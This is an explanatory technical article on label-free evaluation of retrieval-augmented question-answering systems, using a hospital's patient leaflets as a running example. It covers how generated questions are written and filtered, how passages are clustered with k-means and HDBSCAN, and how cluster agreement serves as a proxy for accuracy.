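# Evaluating question-answering systems without labels: generated questions and cluster agreement

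## What is measured, and why labels are often missing

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer drawn from a source such as one document, a company's files or the open web. The people who run the system normally measure how often its answers are correct with a gold dataset, a set of questions paired with answers that people have written or checked. They put the questions to the system and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Many systems have no such dataset. Label-free evaluation is a family of attempts to get a usable score without one. In one method, a language model writes questions from the system's documents, and an answer counts as probably correct if it falls into the same cluster of similar texts as the passage used to write the question.

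### A system that answers from leaflets

*Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries* (Moureau, Davis and Hong, 2025) describes a small and typical case. At the University of Michigan, the researchers uploaded a professional society's patient leaflets on pelvic-floor disorders to a customised version of ChatGPT. When a patient asks about pessary care, for example, the software finds the leaflets most similar to the question and gives them to the model to use in its reply. Baur, Ansorg and colleagues (2025) built and evaluated a similar German-language system for orthopaedic and trauma patients at University Hospital Leipzig, described in *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*.

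Both are retrieval-augmented systems, which fetch passages and then write an answer from them. The survey *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts that the embedding model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Two leaflets on bladder training should have embeddings near each other, and a leaflet on prolapse surgery should be further away. When a question comes in, the system typically embeds it, fetches the nearest passages and gives them to the language model.

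Such a system can fetch the wrong leaflet, or fetch the right one and misreport it. Gan and colleagues therefore distinguish between relevance (whether the answer addresses the question), faithfulness (whether it reflects the fetched passages) and correctness (whether it agrees with a reference answer). A reply that accurately summarises last year's leaflet is relevant and faithful but may still be incorrect. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, matters most to a patient, and by this definition it is also the measure that needs reference answers.

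### Scoring against a gold dataset

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, define the two standard automatic scores. Under exact match an answer is correct only if it appears in the list of gold answers, once the software has put everything in lower case and dropped punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer:

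F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the gold answer to "How long does the operation take?" is "30 minutes". The reply "about 30 minutes" fails exact match, but its precision of 2/3 and recall of 1 give it an F1 of 0.8. The wrong reply "30 hours" has an F1 of 0.5, while the correct reply "Usually half an hour" scores 0 because it shares no words with the gold answer.

Human grading avoids this but can take a lot of expert time. Moureau and colleagues had six specialists rate the replies to only ten common patient questions, using five-point scales for accuracy, clarity, completeness and three other qualities. The leaflet-based system got a median total of 22, against 16 for ordinary ChatGPT. Graders also disagree. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, and a third had to settle those. Many evaluators now ask a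 language model, called a model judge, to grade each answer instead.

### Why there is often no gold dataset

There are many public gold datasets, often built on Wikipedia, but they are of limited help to a hospital or an insurer. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) point out in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* that large open-domain datasets may not represent the specialised material on which most retrieval-augmented systems run, and that labelling this material by hand is expensive enough to delay their adoption. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, list private collections, specialised collections and fresh information among the main reasons for using retrieval. The systems that most need testing therefore tend to have no ready-made test.

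Documents also change. If the society revises a leaflet in March, a gold answer from February may now be wrong, so someone has to keep the gold dataset up to date. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, lists version control and performance after guideline updates among the things to evaluate before a retrieval-augmented system supports live clinical decisions.

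The cost of a label depends mostly on whose time it takes. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level searches over text and images, annotators needed about 10 minutes per question and validators another 4. At a base rate of $7 an hour, that is roughly $1.60 a question. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 rubrics, which list what a good output for a given patient visit must contain. Each rubric took a similar amount of time, 17.7 minutes, but at $100 an hour it cost about $29.50. A language model produced rubrics for $0.02 each.

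Organisations respond by labelling very little. The telecoms dataset in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) has 96 hand-written questions for 479 business documents. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), a French study of company due diligence, collected 20 answers to each of 121 questions drawn up with experts. It used no reference answers, because the team judged that writing an ideal answer to every question would take far more human effort than they could spend. By contrast, 18 annotators made more than 80,000 separate judgments for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025). Few hospitals could label their own leaflets on that scale, let alone repeat the work after each revision.

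Evaluators can spend less on grading. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of clinical answers, medical experts who graded only a few sentences of each answer gave ratings comparable to those from grading every sentence. But even a larger budget would not make the labels complete. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026), which deals with search over company records, points out that annotators cannot read a large collection from end to end, so they miss relevant documents.

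### The label-free procedure in outline

When labels are missing, an evaluator can use a proxy, something they can measure and expect to rise and fall with what they can't measure directly. The proxy here relies on clusters, which are groups of texts whose embeddings lie close together. An algorithm can find these groups without any labels.

A language model writes questions from the system's own passages, and the evaluator records which passage each question came from. An algorithm sorts the passages into clusters. After the system answers the questions, the evaluator embeds each answer, assigns it to a cluster, and checks whether the source passage is in the same cluster. The agreement rate is the share of questions for which it is, and the evaluator uses this rate as a proxy for accuracy.

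If a question comes from the leaflet on pessary care and its answer is clustered with texts about surgical slings, something has probably gone wrong. An answer clustered with texts about pessaries is at least on the right subject, but the central difficulty with the method is knowing how much more to infer. Researchers have studied generated questions, clustering and agreement between answers separately, but no published study appears to have tested this combination against human labels.

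### Three uses of a score

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what it is for. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use its assistant needs an estimate close to the true accuracy, because 95% and 80% lead to different decisions. An estimate that is ten points too high is misleading unless somebody knows about the error.

A developer choosing between two search settings has an easier problem, since only the order of the two matters. A proxy that inflates every system's score by the same amount still ranks the systems correctly. Van Elburg and colleagues found that systems scored higher on generated questions than on human ones, but the search settings ranked mostly the same on both sets.

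Uneven errors, however, change the order of the systems in a ranking. The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. When Kamalloo and colleagues ranked 12 systems by exact match and again by human judgment, tau was only 0.23, so the two rankings agreed on roughly six pairs in ten.

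Someone who wants to find weak areas needs a score that shows correctly where the errors are. A hundred questions spread over twenty topics leave five per topic, too few to tell a weak topic from bad luck. A list of apparent errors may also include many correct answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined systems that answer short questions about images. On one benchmark, a model judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the answers that the official score had counted as errors, depending on the system. A team working through those errors would spend a good part of its time on answers that were correct.

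### From answer keys to generated questions

Researchers have long wanted to score answers without needing many human graders. In the 1999 question-answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference, a US evaluation campaign, assessors judged 37,927 responses by hand, from 41 system runs on 198 questions. The next year, Breck, Burger and colleagues presented a program in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* that could do much of this grading from an answer key. It strips common words and word endings from the key and the response, computes the share of the key's words that appear in the response, and accepts the response if that share passes a threshold. If the key is "Peruvian fishermen", a response that mentions only a fisherman scores one half.

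The program agreed with the human assessors on 93% to 95% of responses, but about 85% of the responses were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would also have agreed most of the time. The program's ranking of the 41 runs is better evidence. Its tau with the official ranking was 0.920, compared with an average of 0.956 for a single human judge against the official panel. Half of the program's clear mistakes involved numbers, and the method cannot account for the word "not". It also needed a person to write the answer key, and she based it partly on responses that the assessors had already seen.

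A few years later, Leidner and Callison-Burch proposed a way to do without that person in *Evaluating Question Answering Systems Using FAQ Answer Injection*. The evaluator takes a question and its answer from a published list of frequently asked questions, inserts the answer at a random place in the document collection, records the place, and then asks the system the question. The system passes if it returns the inserted text. If it fails, the evaluator can trace which component lost the answer, because its location is known. Leidner and Callison-Burch acknowledged that a system also fails if it finds a different and equally good answer elsewhere in the collection, and they had not yet checked the method against human judgment. Cluster agreement depends on the same idea, that knowing where an answer should come from can partly replace knowing what it should say.

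Language models then removed the need for ready-made questions. *Building and Evaluating a QA System with LlamaIndex* (Theja, May 2023) described how a widely available toolkit could generate questions from a user's documents, collect the system's answers, and have a model judge, yes or no, whether each answer matched the passages the system had fetched. The post called these evaluators "label-free". The more recent *CoverSynth* (2026) builds test sets for search systems from unlabelled collections, and clusters the documents so that the questions cover them more evenly.

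### Errors in gold answers

Gold datasets are imperfect standards because their answer keys can omit correct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 301 questions from a popular benchmark. It got 12.6% right by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Much of the gap arose because exact match doesn't credit a correct answer inside a long sentence, but some of it came from omissions in the key. For example, a system could correctly give "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing and score nothing because the annotators had not listed it.

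Other gold answers are false. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. In 26 of those, the question was sound but the recorded answer did not match the document. One entry was missing a minus sign, which turned a 60.3% fall in Amazon's return allowance into a rise. Scales and colleagues manually rechecked the answers to 100 questions about films and books, and concluded that in a third or more of the apparent errors in earlier experiments, the gold answer was incorrect or debatable.

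Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the error was in the question, the reference solution or the grading software in 148 of the 152 cases. In the other four, it was the model's. In one of the 148, the model scored zero for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), although this equals the answer in the key, √6P/18.

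These findings don't give an error rate for gold datasets in general. On those three benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions where every attempt by a strong model had been marked wrong, and Zhang, who works for a vendor of document software, looked at questions that one system had answered confidently and failed. Wrong answer keys are bound to be common among such questions. They lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones, because a strong system loses a point each time it answers correctly, while a weak system would have missed the question anyway. So the better the system, the less safe it is to assume that the gold score is the correct one when a label-free score disagrees with it, and somebody has to read the disputed answers.

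## Generating questions from the passages

Generated questions can be faulty too, and an evaluator without a gold dataset has nothing to compare them with. If three leaflets answer the same question, a correct answer may fall into a different cluster from the source passage and count as an error. If a question repeats the passage almost word for word, even a poor system will find the passage, and the score will be too high. Most steps in writing and filtering questions guard against one of these faults, but several make the other worse.

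### Splitting the documents and choosing passages

The evaluator starts by cutting the documents into passages. Each should deal with one subject, since a passage about both pessaries and surgery has no obvious cluster. Length matters as well. In *AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions about health brochures from a paragraph, a page, a chapter or a whole document at a time. Questions from single paragraphs covered 88% of the core sentences and lists, compared with 76% for pages, 43% for chapters and 18% for whole documents, partly because the model could not handle so much text at once. But the researchers' software rated 69% of the paragraph questions as answerable, compared with 83% of the chapter questions.

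Some passages, such as a list of phone numbers, can't support a sensible question. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) describes a way to filter them out. The organisers drew 1,000 passages at random from a web collection and had GPT-4 score how well each would stand alone as a search result. They ran the prompt once per passage, and errors or malformed output alone eliminated 8.9% of the passages. An evaluator should rerun these failures, because they may have nothing to do with the quality of the text.

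Random sampling is the simplest way to choose passages, but it gives a long leaflet more questions than a short one, regardless of what patients ask about. Hand-built test sets can also cover topics unevenly. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) sorted the documents of a medical search benchmark into 326 clusters. Twenty-six of these clusters held 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the test queries. One of the 26, on immune cells, had 122 documents and one query. Search quality tended to be lower in the under-tested clusters, so the overall average was too favourable.

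Let w be the share of real questions that concern a topic, ŵ the topic's share of the test questions, and μ the system's average score on that topic. Klearman and colleagues give the error in the overall score as a sum over all topics:

bias = Σ (ŵ − w) × μ

Suppose a system answers 90% of pessary questions and 60% of surgery questions correctly. If 70% of patients' questions are about surgery and the rest are about pessaries, its true accuracy is 69%. If 80% of the passages are about pessaries, random sampling will give a score of about 84%. Sampling evenly from the two topics gives 75%, which is still too high, but it also produces a usable score for each topic. The evaluator can reweight those scores after learning what patients ask. Reweighting can't help with a topic that has no questions, so even sampling is safer when the real mix is unknown. Klearman and colleagues look for thinly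 covered topics and have a model write questions for them.

### Prompting for a question, with or without an answer

The basic prompt contains the passage and an instruction to write a question that the passage answers. This is enough for cluster agreement, because the evaluator compares the system's answer with the source passage, not with a reference answer. But a reference answer is useful for filtering, and asking for the answer before the question seems to improve the question. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) uses three models. The first picks a stretch of the passage as the answer, the second writes a question to fit it, and the third tries to answer the question from the passage. The method keeps the question and answer only if the third model's answer matches the one the first model picked.

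K and colleagues tried the same order within a single prompt, telling the model to extract possible answers before writing questions. This raised the share of answerable questions in nearly 88% of their comparisons and usually covered more of the text. It also produced more overlapping questions, because the model often took several answers from one sentence.

An evaluator can also ask the model for the sentence that supports each answer. In *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected a question, an answer and a piece of evidence from each stretch of a biomedical paper, and kept the item only if the evidence appeared in the paper word for word. An exact match shows only that the model did not invent the evidence. Four graduate students rated 210 of the surviving pairs and found 202 perfect, but in most of the other eight, the evidence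 was real and did not fit the question. Lee and colleagues therefore compared embeddings and dropped the 10% of pairs whose evidence seemed to fit the question worst, leaving 411,409.

A model's reference answer is not a gold answer until a person has checked it. How a question can go wrong is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that the pessary leaflet contains this passage:

> Take it out once a week, wash it with mild soap and warm water, and leave it out overnight. Call the clinic if you notice any bleeding.

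A model might write "How often should you take it out?" The passage answers this, but the question alone doesn't make clear what "it" is, so the system might reasonably retrieve a leaflet on catheters. The software probably separated the passage from the heading that named the device, and giving the model both prevents much of this ambiguity. "How often should I take out my pessary to clean it?" is a better question because it names the device and the purpose, and a patient could plausibly ask it. A question with too much detail, such as "How often should a patient remove the pessary, wash it with mild soap and warm water and leave it out overnight?", shares so many words with the passage that almost any search would find the passage.

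### Setting question and user types in advance

Questions generated from a prompt that never changes tend to be alike. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) compared questions from a plain prompt with questions that experts had written about coronavirus research. The plain prompt produced long, detailed questions, often with two parts, while the experts' questions included "What is RANBP2?" and "Where did SARS-CoV-2 originate?"

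The DataMorgana tool lets the evaluator define several sets of categories and give each category a probability. For every question, it draws a document at random and one category from each set, then puts them into the prompt. A hospital might ask for 60% short facts and 40% explanations, with 80% of the questions from patients and 20% from nurses. About 48% of the questions would then be short factual ones from patients.

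The more varied questions are less often answerable from their passages. A model judge found that the passage answered 98% of the plain prompt's questions about the research papers, but only 89% of DataMorgana's. For a government agency's public information, the figures were 96% and 82%. A model told to write an explanatory question for a nurse will write one even when the passage contains nothing suitable, so evaluators who specify question and user types need to filter the questions more carefully.

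It is also hard to know how many question types to use. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* with a procedure called HieraRAG. They generated 5,872 questions with DataMorgana, varying the complexity of the question, the type of answer, and how closely the wording followed the document. They divided each of these three into two, four or eight categories. A system with keyword search and a 10-billion-parameter model answered the questions, and they scored each answer by how similar its embedding was to the reference answer's. They preferred the division whose categories' average scores had the largest standard deviation, reasoning that it reveals the most about strengths and weaknesses.

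| What the categories divide | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the question | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Type of answer | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Closeness of wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

On this measure, eight categories were best for complexity, and four were best for each of the other two. But the measure favours fine divisions, because averages over fewer questions vary more by chance. The eight-way categories had roughly 40 to 60 questions each. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 by chance alone. Fensore and colleagues also checked whether each fine category was a coherent part of its parent, and the complexity categories did poorly despite their wide spread.

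Annotators had trouble telling the fine categories apart, agreeing on 28.6% of the assignments even when a match on the parent category counted. Random guessing among eight categories would match exactly 12.5% of the time, and more often with parent matches allowed. Fensore and colleagues tested only one search method, one model and one collection, and they present the procedure, not the particular numbers, as reusable. Someone with a few hundred questions would do well to start with two to four categories, and to split one only if two people can sort a sample the same way.

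### Can the passage answer the question?

Models sometimes write questions with details that aren't in the passage. A common remedy is to have a model answer the question from the passage and compare the result with the reference answer. Alberti, Andor and colleagues used this kind of filter to build training data in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019). *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) describes a version in which GPT-4 answers its own question again without seeing its first answer, and the pair is discarded if the two answers differ.

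The check removes invented details and wrong reference answers. It also removes sound questions whose answers can take several forms, because "once a week" and "every seven days" do not match as text. This happens more often with questions that ask for explanations than with those that ask for short facts. A weak checking model also causes hard questions to be removed. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker that is different from the model under training, and preferably stronger. It makes sense to choose a checker that differs from the system under test in the same way, since otherwise the check may remove the questions that the system gets wrong.

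Without a reference answer, an evaluator can score how relevant each generated question is to its passage. *Doc2Query--* (2023) describes a filter that keeps only the most relevant share of the generated queries, for example the top 30%. A fixed share discards most of a good set and may keep part of a bad one. Relevance scores can also mislead. In *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025) found no overall correlation between a model's relevance ratings and how well search models performed after training on the questions. They suggest that a bad question may get a high rating because it borrows many words from its passage.

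### Does the question make sense alone, and does only one passage answer it?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found many benchmark questions that make sense only to a reader who already has the right page open. Their own prompt requires each question to be self-contained and forbids explicit references to its source, which rules out phrases such as "according to this leaflet". A person or a model can also filter questions by these rules, reading each question without its passage. This removes "How often should you take it out?", but it also removes questions that patients do ask, such as "Will it hurt?" A system that scores well on the remaining questions may do worse with real patients, who are often vague.

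A question can be clear and still have answers in many passages. "When should I call the clinic?" probably has an answer in every leaflet. Shen and colleagues point out that question writers usually start from one page and assume that no other page holds the answer, an assumption that is less likely to be true as the collection grows. To test it, they have two different search models each fetch ten candidate pages, and another model picks out those that answer the question directly. If there are more than five, the model adds a distinguishing detail to the question, and the process repeats. Human annotators then review the page labels, and they corrected 8% of them.

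A strict rule of one passage per question would discard many ordinary questions. The sample of expert questions that Filice and colleagues print includes "What can respiratory viruses cause?", which a great many papers could answer. Cluster agreement doesn't require this rule. If three passages in the pessary cluster answer a question, a correct answer based on any of them can still agree. The evaluator can record every passage that answers the question, keep the question if those passages share a cluster, and rewrite or drop it if they don't.

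A question that identifies its source paper within a small group can fail to do so in a larger collection, as the results of Lee and colleagues show. For each target paper, they assembled a group of 30, mostly papers with overlapping keywords. From the target's question-answer pairs, they chose the one whose embedding had the greatest total distance from the embeddings of all the pairs in the other 29 papers. The best of nine embedding models ranked the target first for 67.3% of the questions. The figure was 73.7% in random groups of 30 and 24.0% among all 8,211 papers.

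When Lee and colleagues examined the errors in the random groups, they found that many of the "wrong" papers contained a valid alternative answer, although a larger collection also makes any search harder. A question with only one answer among similar papers may have another elsewhere in the collection. These distant duplicates damage cluster agreement more than nearby ones, because an answer from a neighbouring passage usually still agrees, while an answer from another cluster does not. The search for other answers therefore has to cover the whole collection.

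### The round-trip check

The round-trip check tests several of these things at once. The evaluator uses the generated question as a search query and keeps it only if the search returns the source passage. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a strict version in *Promptagator* to clean training data for search models. They had a language model write up to eight questions per document, trained a first search model on all of them, and kept a question only if that model ranked its source document first. Search quality improved on 8 of 11 datasets, and the average gain across all 11 was 2.5 points out of 100.

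Dai and colleagues read the discarded questions and found that most were too general or contained invented details. Some were good questions, but the search model had ranked another document higher. *RPDR* (2026) reports that a related filter cut a training set from 86,000 items to 22,000 and improved the resulting search model. But Gwon and colleagues got about the same results as Dai and colleagues using newer, smaller question-writing models and no filter, which suggests that filtering matters less as models improve.

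All three groups were preparing training data, where losing a good question does little harm. In a test set, the loss distorts the score because the check removes the questions on which a search fails. Suppose there are 1,000 sound questions, and search methods A and B each find the source passage for 800 of them, with 700 in common, so the methods are equally good. If the evaluator filters with A, 800 questions remain, and A finds the source passage for all of them while B finds it for 700, or 87.5%. A method that resembles A will share part of its advantage, since it tends to fail on the same questions.

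A round-trip check with keyword search would discard many more of the questions whose wording differs from the document's, including those of a patient who doesn't know the word "pessary" and asks about "the ring". The evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Fensore and colleagues generated 1,000 questions, about half with wording close to the document and half with different vocabulary. They measured how near the top keyword search placed the source document, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.557 for similar wording and 0.201 for different wording.

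*S^3-R1* (2026) describes a filter that does this deliberately. It keeps a question only if a model can answer it from the 40 documents that a keyword search returns, because the model in training will have to use keyword search. That is sensible for training, but in a test it would hide the weaknesses of keyword search. *DMRetriever* (2025) describes a stricter filter that requires three search models to return the same top passages. This removes the advantage of any one model, but it makes the remaining set even easier. In the example above, a filter that required both A and B to succeed would leave 700 questions, and both methods would score 100%.

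When a question fails the round trip, it is best to read it before deciding whether to discard it. If there isn't time, the evaluator can filter with a different search method from the system's own and keep any question whose source passage appears in the first 20 or 40 results. Scoring the system with and without the filtered-out questions shows how much the filter changes the score.

### Words the asker could not know

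A model that has just read the passage also tends to use terms that a person would learn only from the answer. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured this in 77,004 model-written queries on 100 search topics. Each topic had a short story about what somebody wanted to know, and 263 crowd workers had earlier written queries after reading only these stories. The researchers flagged a concept in a model's query if it was prominent in the relevant documents but appeared in neither the story nor any worker's query. For a story about mad cow disease in humans, for instance, a person might search for its symptoms, while a model's query mentioned "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

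Excluding generic words, they flagged 7.40% of the concepts, and 97 of the 100 topics had at least one flagged concept. Eight models wrote queries from five kinds of prompt, two of which included material from relevant documents.

| What the prompt contained besides the story | Share of concepts flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6.84% |
| An instruction to write as an expert | 5.60% |
| A warning to avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% |
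| Excerpts from relevant documents | 8.02% |
| Ten key terms from relevant documents | 10.16% |

A model that writes questions from passages is always given document text, so the excerpts are the closest match. But even without any text, models can draw on a good deal of knowledge about most topics. The expert prompt had the lowest share largely because its queries were longer, though 41.5% of them contained a flagged concept, compared with 33.5% for the basic prompt and 20.7% for the warning.

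Selecting queries after they were generated worked much better. From the several hundred queries per topic that models had written without document text, Ma and colleagues took the one with the fewest flagged concepts, and in 99 of 100 topics it had none. A prompt only changes the odds that a query contains flagged concepts, and it explained less than 1% of the variation in the flagged share, while the topic explained about 67%. Depending on the model, 62% to 74% of queries already had no flagged concepts, so five candidates were enough to include such a query for 95% of the topics.

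The 99% figure is somewhat inflated because the same software chose the queries and judged the result. When human annotators checked flagged cases, they agreed in only 45.5% of them that a searcher would need to do research to know the concept. The flagged share also explained less than 2% of the variation in overall search scores, so these words make questions unrealistic but may not change the overall scores much.

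A hospital can't copy the method exactly, since it requires many human queries and a set of relevant documents for every topic. But a model can write five questions per passage, and a receptionist or a patient can choose the most natural one. Another model is a poor substitute for that person. Of the concepts that people said needed research, the six models that Ma and colleagues tried classed 16% to 32% as common knowledge.

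### Removing duplicates and measuring the whole set

If a model writes eight questions about one passage, several may be the same question in different words. A system that handles that passage well then gets credit several times for the same answer, and the question set contains less information than its size suggests. The usual remedy is to embed the questions and keep one from each group of near-duplicates.

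Embeddings can also make different questions look identical. One sentence in Lee and colleagues' collection gives the recall of two coronavirus tests, 99.0% for one and 99.2% for the other. The two questions about it differ only in the name of the test, N1 or N2, but have different answers. The evaluator should therefore also compare reference answers before deleting a question. Even true paraphrases can be worth keeping to test whether changes in wording confuse the system, as long as the whole group counts as one question in the score.

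K and colleagues offer four measures for evaluating a finished set of questions without reference questions. They split the document into units, mostly sentences and lists, and match each question to the unit most likely to answer it.

- Answerability is the share of questions whose best match scores above a fixed relevance threshold.
- Coverage is the share of the core units that the questions reach.
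- Non-redundancy is 1 minus the share of questions that repeat another question's unit.
- Structural entropy measures the variety of question forms, such as "what", "why" and "how". It starts from −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the share of each form, and then adjusts for the number of questions. Before that adjustment, a set of nothing but "what" questions has an entropy of 0, and an even mix of "what" and "how" has an entropy of 1.

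To test the measures, K and colleagues showed annotators 24 pairs of question sets and asked which set in each pair was better. Coverage matched the annotators' choice in 19 pairs, answerability in 17, entropy in 14 and non-redundancy in 12. Non-redundancy therefore did no better than chance, and it would also penalise the two questions about coronavirus tests. Coverage and answerability are the more useful measures for comparing two prompts, though the sample is small. None of the four measures shows whether a patient would ask the question.

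### A check on fifty questions

An evaluator can test the whole process in an afternoon. Draw 50 questions at random from the set as it was before filtering, and hide which ones the filters removed. Somebody who knows the users but did not write the prompts should then take each question in this order:

1. Read the question without the passage. Is it clear, and might a real user ask it in these words?
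2. Open the source passage. Does it answer the question completely?
3. Search the other documents, using different words from those in the question. If another passage answers it too, is that passage in the same cluster?
4. Compare the question with the earlier ones. Does it ask for the same fact as any of them?

The order matters because a vague question will seem clear to a reader who has already seen the passage. A question is sound if it passes all four steps. The evaluator then compares the filters' decisions with the reader's.

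Suppose the reader judges 38 of the 50 questions sound, and the filters kept 30, including 27 of the sound ones. Then 3 of the 30 kept questions (10%) are bad, although with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The filters also discarded 11 sound questions. If the round-trip check removed most of those 11, and they use everyday words where the leaflets use medical ones, the filtered set is too easy and those questions should go back in.

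## Clustering the passages and scoring the answers

In an invented example, a hospital cuts its leaflets into 1,000 passages, and an algorithm sorts them into 20 clusters. After filtering, an evaluator keeps two questions per passage and puts all 2,000 to the hospital's question-answering system, which attempts every one. For 1,640 questions, the answer falls into the same cluster as the source passage, so the agreement rate is A = 1,640 / 2,000 = 0.82. The same answers would probably score higher with 5 clusters and lower with 200, so the rate means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator made the clusters.

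### Embedding the passages

The choice of embedding model determines what the texts in a cluster have in common. For *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), the researchers wanted to group students' posts by writing style, regardless of topic. They compared four ways of representing a post and picked the one that best separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students.

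A hospital, by contrast, wants two passages on pessaries to be close together even if one is a list of warnings and the other a friendly introduction. It can run a similar test without labels, because it knows which leaflet each passage came from. If each leaflet covers one subject, the better model is the one that more clearly distinguishes same-leaflet pairs of passages from different-leaflet pairs. Some models also accept an instruction with the text. For a set of banking questions, *LLMs Enable Bag-of-Texts Representations for Short-Text Clustering* (2025) used the instruction "Represent the bank purpose for retrieval".

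It helps to scale each embedding to length 1 before clustering. Xia, Yamangil and Wang (2026), in *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, did this when they grouped the questions that users put to a legal system. The squared distance between two embeddings x and y then depends only on their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

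‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are therefore about 0.45 apart, and texts with a similarity of 1 are at the same point.

### Grouping the passages with k-means

The evaluator tells the k-means algorithm how many clusters to make, and this number is k. The algorithm then looks for k centres such that the passages are close to their nearest centre. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, gives the quantity to minimise as

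Q = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

where n is the number of passages, xᵢ is the embedding of passage i, and cⱼ is the centre of cluster j. The software picks k starting centres and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each passage to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the passages assigned to it.

Clustering stops when no passage changes cluster. In a small example, six passages have one-number embeddings, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. The first step leaves the passage at 1 on its own and assigns the other five to the second centre, which moves to their average, 6.4. The passages at 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch clusters. The centres then move to 2 and 9, no passage switches again, and Q is 0.67.

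Neither step can increase Q, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (von Luxburg, 2009) explains that the result depends mostly on how many starting centres fall in each true cluster. If two centres start among the pessary passages and none among the catheter passages, k-means may split the pessary passages in two and group the catheter passages with another subject. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest Q.

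### HDBSCAN and its unassigned passages

McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, criticise k-means because the user has to choose k, every point must join a cluster even if it belongs nowhere, and the method assumes clusters are regular and rounded. They prefer HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points and can leave the others unassigned.

HDBSCAN first finds each passage's core distance, the distance to its tenth nearest neighbour, say. It then replaces the ordinary distance d between two passages with the mutual reachability distance:

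d*(x, y) = max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

If two passages are 0.2 apart but one of them has a core distance of 0.5, the algorithm treats them as 0.5 apart, which moves isolated passages away from everything else. It then links passages whose new distance is below a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold, which breaks up the groups. When a piece smaller than the minimum cluster size breaks off, its passages drop out. When a group splits into two or more pieces that reach the minimum, each becomes a new cluster. Finally, the algorithm selects clusters that do not overlap, favouring those that keep many passages over a wide range of thresholds. Any passage outside the selected clusters stays unassigned.

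HDBSCAN can leave far too many passages unassigned, when ideally it would leave out only text like phone lists and copyright notices. In *SemEnrich* (2026), it assigned only 66,477 of the 184,535 sentences from radiology reports, or 36%, while k-means necessarily assigned them all. Xia and colleagues tuned HDBSCAN extensively, but it still left about a third of the legal questions unassigned. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), the unassigned share of papers ranged from 4.4% to nearly 74%, depending on how the researchers represented the papers. Even the 4.4% result was poor, because HDBSCAN had put almost all the papers into three clusters. K-means recovered the known subject categories better.

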